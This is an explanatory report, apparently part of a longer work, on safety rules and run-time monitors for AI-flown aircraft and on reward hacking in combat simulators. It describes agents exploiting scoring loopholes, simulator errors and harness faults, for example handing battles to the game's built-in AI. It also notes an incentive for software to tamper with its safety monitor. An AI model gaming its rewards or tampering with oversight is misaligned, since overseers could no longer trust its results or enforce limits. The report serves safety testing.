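The safety limits exist for training, and an enemy pilot would not observe them. The Navy commander in The War Zone argued that when two fighters meet, the goal is always to take the first shot. But in training, pilots often fight on after that shot until there is an obvious winner, and they can forget they might already be dead. By that first-shot standard, Heron's program did what a fighter is supposed to do, and peacetime habits handicapped Banger. He said he might not be comfortable risking a collision or taking a shot from the front, and that "the AI would exploit that".

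The same commander explained why human pilots would seldom try it even without the ban. In a head-on meeting, the gun is in range for about three seconds, during which the pilot has to judge the range, line up with the target's path, aim ahead of it and avoid colliding with it. He called it a low-probability shot. The simulator made it far easier, because the cone only had to touch the target, with no need to aim ahead, and the program knew exactly where both aircraft were. Some of Heron's advantage would therefore disappear in a real aircraft, and that part is closer to a simulator exploit than to a scoring loophole. The simulator also spared Banger the physical strain of the turns, some of them at nine times the force of gravity.

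Even a perfect simulator would not remove the incentive for near-collisions, because a real F-16 that passed 100 feet from its opponent would earn the same points under the same rule. The missing bubble is therefore a scoring loophole, at least for anyone who wants both aircraft to return safely. It would also matter in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range can fly into the debris. The head-on shot itself is harder to call a loophole, because the aim of the contest was to score kills and the shot produced them.

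But DARPA had also asked for basic fighter manoeuvres, and a fight that ends at the first meeting contains very few. If the organisers had given no credit for damage from beyond 135 degrees, the programs would have had to manoeuvre for position, and Control Zone's training would have been worth more. Heron might still have won 5–0, but that result would have measured the skill the contest was meant to test, and it would have been a fairer comparison with a pilot trained not to take the winning shot.

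Whether head-on attack is a good tactic also depends on whether a pilot is aboard. Heron lost 4 of its 20 fights against Lockheed, a rate that no air force would accept for its pilots but might accept for cheap drones. Pope and colleagues suggested that their agent would suit missions where self-preservation is paramount. As the runner-up's developers, they had reason to favor it, but the suggestion fits the way it flew. Banger said that if he had an autonomous system with him against a single enemy, he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot".

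The first job proposed for such a system was less suitable. General James Holmes, then head of Air Combat Command, told Aviation Today (2020) that he would like to try AI dogfighting first in the squadrons that play the enemy in exercises. Those squadrons fly against crewed aircraft, so the 500-foot rule applies, and a program that flew like Heron could kill the pilot it was training.

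## Should a safety rule cost points, end the run or be enforced by a separate system?

AlphaDogfight's rules ended a fight when an aircraft fell below the minimum altitude, but did not penalise a near-collision. DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), put software in control of a real F-16 with people on board, so it needed safety rules that the contest lacked. Engineers can write such a rule in at least six ways. They can deduct points, scale the score down, end the run, cap the average number of violations, or rank safety above points. They can also have a separate monitor enforce the limit by overriding the software, an approach called run-time assurance.

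### One altitude limit, written six ways

Suppose a drone flies a course over hills and must stay above 500 feet. The high route earns 10 points, while the low route earns 16 but takes the drone below the limit once. In the table, R is the points for the task, n is the number of violations in a run, and E is the average over many runs.

| Form | Formula | What pays near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | score = R − p × n | Crossing it whenever that earns more than p |
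| Multiplier | score = R × mⁿ, with m between 0 and 1 | Crossing it whenever that multiplies R by more than 1/m |
| Termination | score = points earned before the first violation | Crossing it late, when little is left to earn |
| Constraint | maximise E[R] while E[n] ≤ d | Using up the allowance |
| Strict priority | lowest E[n] first; E[R] only breaks ties | Avoiding any activity that carries a risk |
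| Run-time assurance | action = the software's if safe, otherwise the backup's | Pushing against the limit and letting the monitor catch it |

A drone can offset a deduction by earning enough points. With a deduction of 5, the low route scores 11 and beats the high one. Raising the deduction to 7 lowers that score to 9, so the high route wins. But if someone then adds four points' worth of targets to the low route, it scores 13 and wins again.

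A multiplier of 0.5 cuts the low route to 8 points. It works better when more points are at stake, because the low route would have to earn more than 20 before the multiplier is applied to be worthwhile. But each further violation removes fewer points than the one before (16 points become 8, then 4, then 2), so a drone that has already broken the limit several times loses little by breaking it again. Some driving benchmarks use multipliers.

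Ending the run takes away the points the drone would have earned afterwards, so the penalty is large at the first target and shrinks to nothing by the last. If the drone mostly loses points as it goes, ending the run early improves its score. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained software to balance a pendulum for 200 steps and stopped the run if it tipped too far. The original reward deducted points for tilt, speed and effort, so the best possible total was zero. Software that lost 0.1 points a step would finish on −20, while software that lost a full point a step but let the pendulum fall within ten steps would lose at most 10. They added 5 points to every step so that keeping the pendulum up scored more than letting it fall.

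*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) first used a similar combination. A simulated F-16 flew down a tunnel, losing points for straying from the centre, and touching the wall reset the run. Search then switched to rewards for passing targets, and finally to rewards that grew from 100 for the first target to 38,000 for the last. With growing rewards, an aircraft halfway through the targets has collected only a quarter of the available points, so a crash there still forfeits the other three quarters. Reinforcement learning still didn't produce an agent that could reliably fly the tunnel.

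A constraint counts violations separately from points. If d is 0.1, the drone can take the low route in one run out of ten, for an average of 10.6 points. That limit would stay the same even if the low route were worth 1,000 points, because points can't offset violations. The drone can still use its whole allowance, though, and because the limit applies to the average, ten violations in one run and none in the next 99 also satisfy the rule.

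One common way to train a system under a constraint is to raise the deduction for violations while their average number is above the limit, and lower it while the average is below. The deduction can then grow until it outweighs any reward. But if an engineer copies its final value into the scoring rule for another course and stops adjusting it, the deduction is fixed again, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

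Under strict priority, no number of points can make up for a higher risk of violating the safety rule. If a gust pushes the drone below the altitude limit once in 10,000 runs on the high route, staying on the ground ranks higher because it carries less risk, even though it scores zero. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but the rule is then effectively a constraint.

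### A monitor with its own controls

The other five forms work only through the score, so a badly trained drone can still break the limit, no matter how many points it loses. Run-time assurance instead acts on the drone's commands. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test, with authority to intervene and guide the system to a fail-safe condition.

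In the simplest version, the monitor passes on the software's command if the result would be safe and otherwise switches control to a backup controller. The result counts as safe only if the backup could still recover from it. Being inside the limit isn't enough, because a drone at 510 feet in a steep dive is above its floor but may be unable to stay there. For the pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues' monitor simulated up to 100 steps of backup control before it let a command through.

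A less abrupt version makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, developed one for aircraft and tried it in simulation. Its basic formula is:

action = the command closest to the requested one, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here h measures the distance to the limit and is positive on the safe side, and dh/dt is how fast that distance changes. The designer chooses the function α, which sets how fast the aircraft may approach the limit. If α(h) is a tenth of h per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above its floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 100 feet above the floor it may descend at no more than 10 feet per second. The aircraft can get closer and closer to the floor without crossing it. A function h that makes this possible is called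 a control barrier function.

A monitor that works as a switch leaves the software in control until the last moment, then takes control away from it. If the monitor makes only the smallest correction needed, the software can keep pushing against the limit indefinitely. Both methods block the low route, however many points it would earn, provided the monitor correctly predicts what the aircraft will do. Molnar and colleagues point out that their formula ignores the limits of the controls, so it could command a climb the aircraft can't perform, and that capping the command gives up the formal guarantee. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

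### The X-62A and its safety trips

ACE's aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The software learned by fighting billions of simulated engagements. ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that it consistently beat human pilots in simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. But those simulations had no rule against overloading the airplane's structure, so the software could win a simulated fight with a turn too violent for any real F-16. The team added structural limits before the live flights.

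Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told the magazine that the software moved to live engagements only when simulations showed it was routinely safe. This condition is sensible, but it covers only the dangers included in the simulator, and the airframe limits had been left out. In the first live tests, AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 flights under AI control between 1 and 16 December 2022, all against simulated opponents. Hefron told DARPA (2023) that there were no major issues but some results differed from simulation, as he had expected.

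The aircraft's safety therefore didn't depend on the software's training. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. This is a switching monitor, and it is also a termination rule for the software, which loses control of the aircraft. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the team didn't change the trips when it upgraded the jet for AI. He said every test had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

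Because the trips didn't depend on the AI, engineers could change the AI quickly. An official told AFRL that teams could retrain an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety issues. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 flights.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first such test in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Their closest distance was still four times the 500 feet that the training rule requires, whereas the AlphaDogfight winner had sometimes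 passed within 100 feet.

The evidence for how safely the software flew comes from official statements, which cover different things. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes an unidentified speaker in DARPA's video, who said there were no violations of the training rules in the campaign and that the jet's safety features let the team take "elevated technical risks". Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to them. None of these statements includes the number of automatic trips, and a trip just before the software broke a rule would have prevented the violation, so it would not appear in the record of violations.

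Officials also withheld the results of the fights, so outsiders can't tell how much fighting the software did while obeying the rules. A program could have obeyed them all by keeping well away from its opponent. Hefron argued that asking who won misses the nuance of the testing, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Valpiani said in the same briefing that there was no path to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

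Later tests have kept a pilot on board. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes Have Remy, a project in which Lockheed's software practised evading missiles over more than 100 test points. The project included algorithms that monitor how closely the AI's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could show that the simulator is inaccurate before the aircraft gets near a limit.

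In April 2026 the school ran two more programmes on the X-62A. HAVE HOLIDAYS tested enhanced safety rules that stop autonomous vehicles from exceeding limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In HAVE HEAT, an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

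DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one of Project Venom's F-16s, which come from the ordinary fleet. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that the test pilot can use a switch to move between human and AI control. The engineers left the jet's core software unchanged.

### Fourteen attempts to break a limit

The X-62A's safety trips take the controls away completely. In September 2024, a research team flew a gentler monitor, called Guardrails, on the same aircraft. It supervised a human pilot who was told to try to break the limits. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe 14 test points in five flights. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

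Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It takes h to be the smallest safety margin along that path, and then mixes two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

If h falls to zero or below, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how early the monitor steps in. The backup contributes about 5 percent of the command when βh is 3 and about half when βh is 0.7. To limit g-forces, the monitor simply kept the pilot's request between 0.2 and 4 g.

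In the altitude test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds commanding rolls towards a virtual fence. The monitor cancelled most of each command, and the aircraft flew along the fence. Other tests combined the fence, the altitude limits and the g limits.

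Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points. That holds for the fence and the altitude limits, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The monitor had capped the requested g-force rather than the actual g-force, and the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. A slightly lower cap would fix this.

The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept passing back and forth. Near the floor, the monitor intervened earlier than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the team suggests preventing with further limits. Speed was not a protected quantity, so a run could still succeed when the aircraft lost a lot of it.

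A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits tests a monitor harder than normal flying does, but can try only a limited number of manoeuvres in five flights. A learning system that gained points from high g-forces could practise against the same monitor millions of times, and it would find small overshoots like these.

### Learning to lean on the monitor

Software that trains with a monitor may never learn to be safe without it. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups. The set-ups differed in the task, the learning method, the type of monitor (if any) and the way training treated violations and interventions. The researchers then ran each trained agent 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

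The main task was docking a spacecraft. The agent starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to arrive at less than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforces a speed limit that tightens as the agent gets closer, to about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and about 0.24 at 20. Some agents also lost points in training for speeding or for needing the monitor to intervene. The results cover one learning method, with the task in two or three dimensions.

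| Task and monitor | Safety deductions in training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, monitor predicts the backup's path | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, monitor predicts the backup's path | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, monitor predicts the backup's path | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, monitor predicts the backup's path | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, monitor uses a fixed boundary | No | 85% | 83% |
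| 2D, monitor uses a fixed boundary | Yes | 88% | 89% |

The agents in the first row clearly depend on the monitor. Those in the fifth row do too, although they docked almost as often without it. The monitor intervened an average of 242 times in runs of about 349 steps, and when it was off, the agents broke the safety limits in about 155 of 230 steps. Training with deductions reduced interventions to about one per run.

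This may be because of how commands were recorded during training. When the monitor overrode a command, the agents without deductions still recorded their own command, together with the reward that followed from the monitor's. A reckless burst of thrust could therefore be rewarded as if it had produced a safe approach. Recording the monitor's command instead gave worse results. None of the agents trained that way with the fixed-boundary monitor and this learning method docked at all, with or without the monitor.

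Agents with identical settings could also differ in whether they became dependent on the monitor, depending on the random numbers they started from. Across all the experiments, the agents that performed most consistently had trained without a monitor and lost points for each violation. Training this way is possible only in simulation, where an agent can break the limits thousands of times without hurting anybody.

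Software's reliance on a safety monitor is sometimes acceptable. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes software that chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. With a monitor, it needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps than without, and the reward alone couldn't replace the monitor. The paper presents this as a benefit, because the software can use longer intervals when something else guarantees safety. That is reasonable if the software and monitor always operate together, but testers then have to approve them as a pair and test them again whenever the monitor changes.

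### Should an intervention lose points?

An intervention means that the software commanded an action the monitor classified as unsafe, even if nothing unsafe happened. The docking agents that needed the monitor 242 times a run docked at nearly the same rate as those that needed it about once. But if the monitor failed to act once in every 1,000 times it was needed, it would fail about every fourth run with the first group and less than once in 900 runs with the second.

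Deducting points each time the monitor intervenes therefore seems worthwhile in training. Hamilton and colleagues found that this made agents less likely to depend on the monitor, though it didn't always prevent dependence, and they left the size of the deduction to later work. As with any deduction, an agent can accept it when doing so gains more points than it loses. But while the monitor works, the agent can only come to rely on it, because the monitor still enforces the safety limit.

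The deduction also depends on when the monitor intervenes. Guardrails intervened early near the altitude floor, so a program that lost points for each intervention there would learn to avoid airspace it was allowed to use. If the software could switch off the monitor or distort its readings, the deduction would encourage it to do so, much as a penalty for disobeying vetoes encourages a drone to cut its operator's link. The software must therefore be unable to tamper with the monitor or its sensors.

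In an acceptance test, it makes more sense to count interventions separately from the score and set a limit on them. Suppose one system scores 30 with no interventions and another scores 33 with 40 interventions. If each intervention deducts 0.05 points, the second system still wins 31 to 30, and the total doesn't show the 40 interventions that are the reason to worry about it. With a separate count, testers know to check which interventions were necessary and which were false alarms. They can also compare scores with the monitor on and off, although the score with it off usually has to come from simulation. For the X-62A's dogfights, this would mean reporting the number of automatic trips alongside the number of wins, and officials have given neither number.

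## What shortcuts have agents found in combat simulators and wargames?

Agents in combat simulators have driven tanks across ground that no real tank could cross, and have let damaged enemies recover in order to shoot them again. These accounts come from people who ran the experiments, unlike Tucker Hamilton's story of the drone and its operator. Most are short because the researchers were working on something else, and several omit how the developers fixed the problem.

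### Eurisko's fleets, 1981 and 1982

The best-known early case involves Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb. Douglas Lenat, then a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it and applied it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a tabletop naval wargame set in the science-fiction universe of Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet, following a long book of design rules, and the fleets then fight. Eurisko designed fleets, tested them against one another in simulated battles and revised the designs. Lenat entered one in a national tournament in 1981 and won.

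Most players brought a few large ships, but Lenat brought 96 ships, most of them slow and armed with many small weapons. George Johnson, a journalist who profiled the program in 1984, described heavy armour that made the ships clumsy, but Lenat told Malcolm Gladwell, for a 2009 New Yorker article, that they had no defence and would sink after one hit.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to give more weight to a fleet's agility. By Lenat's account, Eurisko then found that a fleet could stay agile by destroying its own damaged ships. For example, if a rule rates a fleet by its least agile ship, a fleet with ratings of 6, 6 and 0 scores 0, but it scores 6 if it destroys the crippled ship. Lenat won again. He said the organisers told him they would end the tournament if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

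Opponents and referees witnessed the victories, but the account of what Eurisko contributed comes from Lenat. He looked through the program's results each morning and steered its search, and he estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent. For decades outsiders had no copy of the code to check his account against.

The referees applied the rules correctly, so both fleets' tactics count as scoring loopholes. No one can say whether the tactics would work in a real battle, because Traveller's world exists only in its rulebook. The organisers could only keep changing the rules, and their first change created the incentive to scuttle ships.

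### Tanks on impassable ground

Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory wanted software that could command a brigade. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario called TigerClaw, in which a Blue Force must cross a wadi (a dry river valley), defeat a Red Force and take ground on the other side. The researchers built one version in a modified StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and another in OpSim, a military planning simulator.

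In the StarCraft II version, the agent earned 10 points when Blue crossed the wadi and 10 for each Red unit destroyed. It lost 10 when Blue retreated across the wadi and 10 for each Blue unit destroyed. Without the penalty for retreating, the agent could have moved Blue back and forth, earning 10 points for each advance, like the patrol robot that shuttled between two checkpoints.

In early experiments, an agent found that armoured units could cross terrain the simulator should have made impassable. This is a simulator exploit, because real tanks would have been stuck. Goecks and colleagues don't say which of the two simulators had the fault or how they fixed it. In the StarCraft II version, the wadi had only a few crossing points, so tanks that could cross anywhere would have avoided the hardest part of the mission.

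The trick didn't show in the score because a tank that reaches the far bank earns the same points by either route. Goecks and colleagues write that developers often miss this kind of exploit during training and notice it only when they examine the trained agent's behaviour. Their StarCraft II set-up ran 8 million training steps a day, and the agents needed more than 40 million, so a developer who checked only the finished agent would have lost at least five days of computing.

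Spotting a shortcut also requires knowing what tanks can do. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study of mission planning, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) warn that people unfamiliar with the field might not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so can't write a reward that discourages it.

Goecks and colleagues also worried that the agents would sacrifice units whenever this raised the final score. They deducted points for losses but found the deduction hard to balance against the other goals. Under their point values, losing one Blue unit while destroying one Red unit leaves the score unchanged, and the bonus for crossing the wadi offsets the loss of one unit. A real commander could make the same trade, so any fault lies in the scoring rule.

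A related problem could arise in OpSim, where the reward deducted 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed and, at every step, 0.01 points per kilometre from the goal. A unit 20 kilometres away would lose a point every five steps. If a destroyed unit no longer counted towards the distance, the agent could gain by losing its most distant units early. The results give no sign that it did. Over 100 test battles, the agent lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4.

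### Two tricks in one StarCraft benchmark

Two more cases come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier or vehicle. Samvelyan and colleagues released it in 2019 to test whether such agents could learn to cooperate. Its developers recalled both cases in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers.

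The developers had used reward shaping, giving agents points for damage to an enemy's health or shields. But the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, regrow over time. The agents let Protoss units recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing them off. Suppose a unit has 50 health and 50 shield. Killing it immediately earns 100 points. Stripping its shield three times and letting it regrow each time earns 150, and the agents can still kill it for another 100.

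The developers patched this, but the collection doesn't describe the fix. A bonus for each kill might not have been enough, because the agents could still have collected points from the shields before killing the unit. Deducting a point for every point of shield that regrows would work better. Each cycle of damage and recovery would then earn nothing, and the agents could never get more than 100 points from that unit. TigerClaw's deduction for retreating works the same way.

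The second trick appeared in experiments without reward shaping. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over the units and won the battles. Jakob Foerster, one of the developers, called that AI "pretty competent". He said that rewards were rising and the team thought its agents were learning to fight, until it looked at their behaviour.

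The fault was in the harness. The interface between the game and the learning software credited the agents with victories won by the game's built-in AI. The scoring rule was sound, because the team wanted agents that won battles, and the game simulated the fighting correctly. Samvelyan and colleagues fixed the fault by changing the interface's logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

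### Boats, boxes and fireballs

The collection also describes a 2016 case in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three of them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The designers could close this scoring loophole by awarding points for each target only once per lap.

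In another OpenAI experiment, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added walls around the playing area and a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over the hiders' defences.

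Dharna and colleagues classify both tricks as weaknesses in the environment, though they acknowledge that the first could also count as a flaw in the reward. The two tricks differ in a way that matters to a tester. The first is a loophole in the rules of the game, since children in an open field could also run away behind a board. The second is a simulator exploit. Nobody can move a box by pushing on it while standing on top, but the simulator allowed this because agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground.

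In the third case, the simulator was itself a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained it to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs and even extinguished fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The researchers made the simulator's predictions more random, which made its mistakes harder to exploit, but the network could still be wrong about monsters.

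### Why the kind of shortcut decides the repair

Deducting points for a system's unwanted behavior may solve the problem, depending on where the error was.

| Case | Kind | Reported repair | What a large enough penalty would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet sinks its own damaged ships | Scoring loophole | None | Other ways of raising the agility rating |
| Agents let shields regrow | Scoring loophole | A patch, without details | Little, if it matches the points regrown |
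| Boat circles in a lagoon | Scoring loophole | None | Other places with reappearing targets |
| Tanks cross impassable ground | Simulator exploit | Not stated | Wrong terrain, for both sides |
| Monsters never shoot | Simulator exploit | More random predictions | Wrong monsters |
| Agents leave the map | Harness fault | New boundary logic | Two programs sharing one score |

Changing the points is the right kind of repair for a scoring loophole, although the details can be difficult. A penalty might stop an agent from exploiting a simulator error, but the error would still distort the test. If tanks lose points for entering ground that should be impassable, Blue may learn to avoid it. But Red's tanks could still attack across it, and Blue would learn to defend against an attack that couldn't happen in reality.

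A penalty for leaving the StarCraft map would have discouraged the agents from handing their units over to the built-in AI. But an agent that left by accident would still have got the AI's help, and testers would have had to work out which program won each battle. Changing the boundary made it clear which program had won.

The opposite mistake is to correct the simulator when the problem is in the scoring. Shields would still regrow in a more accurate model, so the agents would still have a reason to wait.

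### Rewards that fail without a shortcut

An agent with a badly chosen reward sometimes just becomes more reckless, or learns less than its designers expected, instead of finding a spectacular trick.

In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues at RAND trained agents in the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), a standard combat simulator of the US Department of Defense. In highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles, the agents learned to cooperate, with the strike aircraft taking advantage of jammers and decoys. But the researchers warn that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, and they recommend designing them to capture both risk and intent. For example, if the reward counts only destroyed missile sites, an agent scores the same whether or not its pilotless strike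 aircraft returns.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that there are few real missions against air defences to learn from, and that virtually all of them succeeded. Developers therefore have little to compare with a surprising simulated mission, especially one that fails.

Toubman (2020) made a more controlled comparison in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University. Toubman trained a pair of simulated fighters to shoot down a single opponent, giving them eight missiles and ten minutes. A missile always killed its target if it flew 50 kilometres or less to reach it, but the chance of a kill fell to 90 percent at 63 kilometres, 10 percent at 71 and zero at 80. Toubman tested three rewards in four scenarios, with 150 training runs for each combination.

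| Reward | What it paid for | Average win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 1 for a win, otherwise 0 | 63.5% |
| Hand-shaped | 0.75 to 1 for a win, up to 0.25 for a loss | 62.5% |
| Kill probability | The chance that each missile would kill its target | 71.5% |

The hand-shaped reward gave more for a quick win with few missiles. For a loss, it gave more the longer the pair survived and the more missiles it fired. This was meant to help the pair learn from defeats, but it did no better than the plain reward. The difference in the table is not statistically significant.

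Toubman blames the extra terms for missiles and time. The published formulas suggest a more specific reason. After each fight, the learning program turned the reward r into a change in the weights of the rules it had used:

change in weight = 100 × (r − 0.5), but never less than −25

A loss earned at most 0.25 points, so every loss changed the weights by −25, however long the pair had survived. This was the same change as under the plain reward, so the partial credit for losing well had no effect on learning. A win raised the weights by 25 to 50, compared with 50 under the plain reward, so the shaping's only effect was to reinforce slow or wasteful wins less.

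The lower limit also accidentally disabled a loophole. A losing pair could have earned 0.125 points by firing all eight missiles with no chance of a hit, but the limit kept those points from affecting what the pair learned.

The third reward, which Toubman and four colleagues had proposed in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (2015), was meant to reduce the effect of luck. A missile with a good chance of a kill can miss and a poor shot can hit, and a pair that wins with a poor shot learns to take more of them. Under this reward, a missile with a 10 percent chance of a kill earns 0.1 points whether or not it would have succeeded. If the next has an 80 percent chance, it earns 80 percent of the remaining 0.9 points, or 0.72, for a total of 0.82.

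That total is also the probability that at least one of the two missiles would have killed the target (1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82). This reward therefore has the same goal as "win or lose" but averages out the luck of individual missiles, whereas the hand-shaped reward added other goals. However, this reward depends on the simulator's kill probabilities. If these were too high at long range, the pair would learn to fire from too far away.

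Toubman reports no shortcuts by the trained fighters. But the experiment measured how often they won, and an agent's results can look good while it exploits an error, as happened with the tanks in TigerClaw.

### How common are shortcuts?

The 2026 collection can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are, because its authors advertised for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and contacted researchers they thought might have one. Of the 26 stories, 16 were new and ten were already public. Nobody knows how many projects they came from. If there were 100 projects, about a quarter had a shortcut or some other surprise, and if there were 10,000, about one in 400 did.

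The stories also depend on memory. Dharna and colleagues write that the StarCraft agents began leaving the map after the developers had patched the shield trick, but Foerster places that behavior in the first experiments. Both events may well have happened as described, but because their order is uncertain, a tester couldn't use this account to determine whether the patch led to the next trick.

A different bias makes shortcuts look rarer than they are, because people can't report the ones they don't notice. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One agent achieved an unprecedented success rate of 40 percent. Its developers then found that it stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mold, and hallucinated. While the agent hallucinates, the monsters around it keep changing their appearance, and the test software recorded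 a success when one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle. The fault had always been there, but earlier agents hadn't found it. If weak agents haven't exploited a test, that is therefore little evidence that a stronger one won't.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their cases are varied enough that it is hard to dismiss shortcuts as one careless team's mistakes, but "commonplace" is a claim about frequency. To estimate how often unexpected behaviour occurs, researchers would have to choose a set of projects before knowing how they turned out and examine every trained agent equally closely.

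### When the surprise is the point

Military planners, however, run wargames partly to find tactics nobody has thought of, so an agent that never surprised them would be of little use. The RAND project with AFSIM, for instance, aimed to develop new ways of conducting air operations.

*AI Finds A Way* gives the example of Diplodocus, a Meta agent that plays a version of Diplomacy without conversation. Diplomacy is a board game of alliances and war between the European powers. Diplodocus tended to build a fleet as Germany, which people usually play with armies. Once, as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, reconquered it later and finished in a very strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, now fights harder for easily defended areas when he is under attack, as Diplodocus did. He still avoids its full opening as Germany, which might improve his average result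 but could ruin a game he would otherwise do well in.

Diplodocus's surprises are useful because people play Diplomacy by the same rules, so whatever wins for the agent can win for them. A tactic that wins in a combat simulator may not work in a real battle. The tanks' route across impassable ground was new, but it would be disastrous as a real plan, and leaving the StarCraft map wasn't a tactic at all. A planner might find something worth keeping only among the scoring loopholes, because those tricks would work outside the simulator. A commander might decide that getting across the wadi was worth sacrificing a unit, and some air forces might accept AlphaDogfight's head-on attacks if no pilot was aboard.

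Whether a shortcut is acceptable also depends on the agent's purpose. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) distinguishes agents that help develop tactics, which can be creative with few restrictions, from simulated opponents for pilot training, which need to behave realistically. A trainee who learns to beat an impossible manoeuvre has wasted that training time.

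Planners who want new tactics therefore need to tell them apart from errors. One way is to repeat a surprising run in a second simulator. The Army team had TigerClaw in both StarCraft II and OpSim, so tanks that crossed impassable ground in one would have stopped at its edge in the other, unless both simulators had the same fault. But building every scenario twice takes a lot of work.

Someone also has to choose which of thousands of simulated fights to check. Li and Castor, in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained models to predict the outcome of simulated two-against-two air battles between agents from a DARPA programme. When such a model makes a confident prediction that turns out to be wrong, an expert has reason to watch the recording. The winner may have found a new tactic or a flaw in the simulator, and the expert can't tell which from the prediction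 alone.

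## Can a driving system raise its score by driving less?

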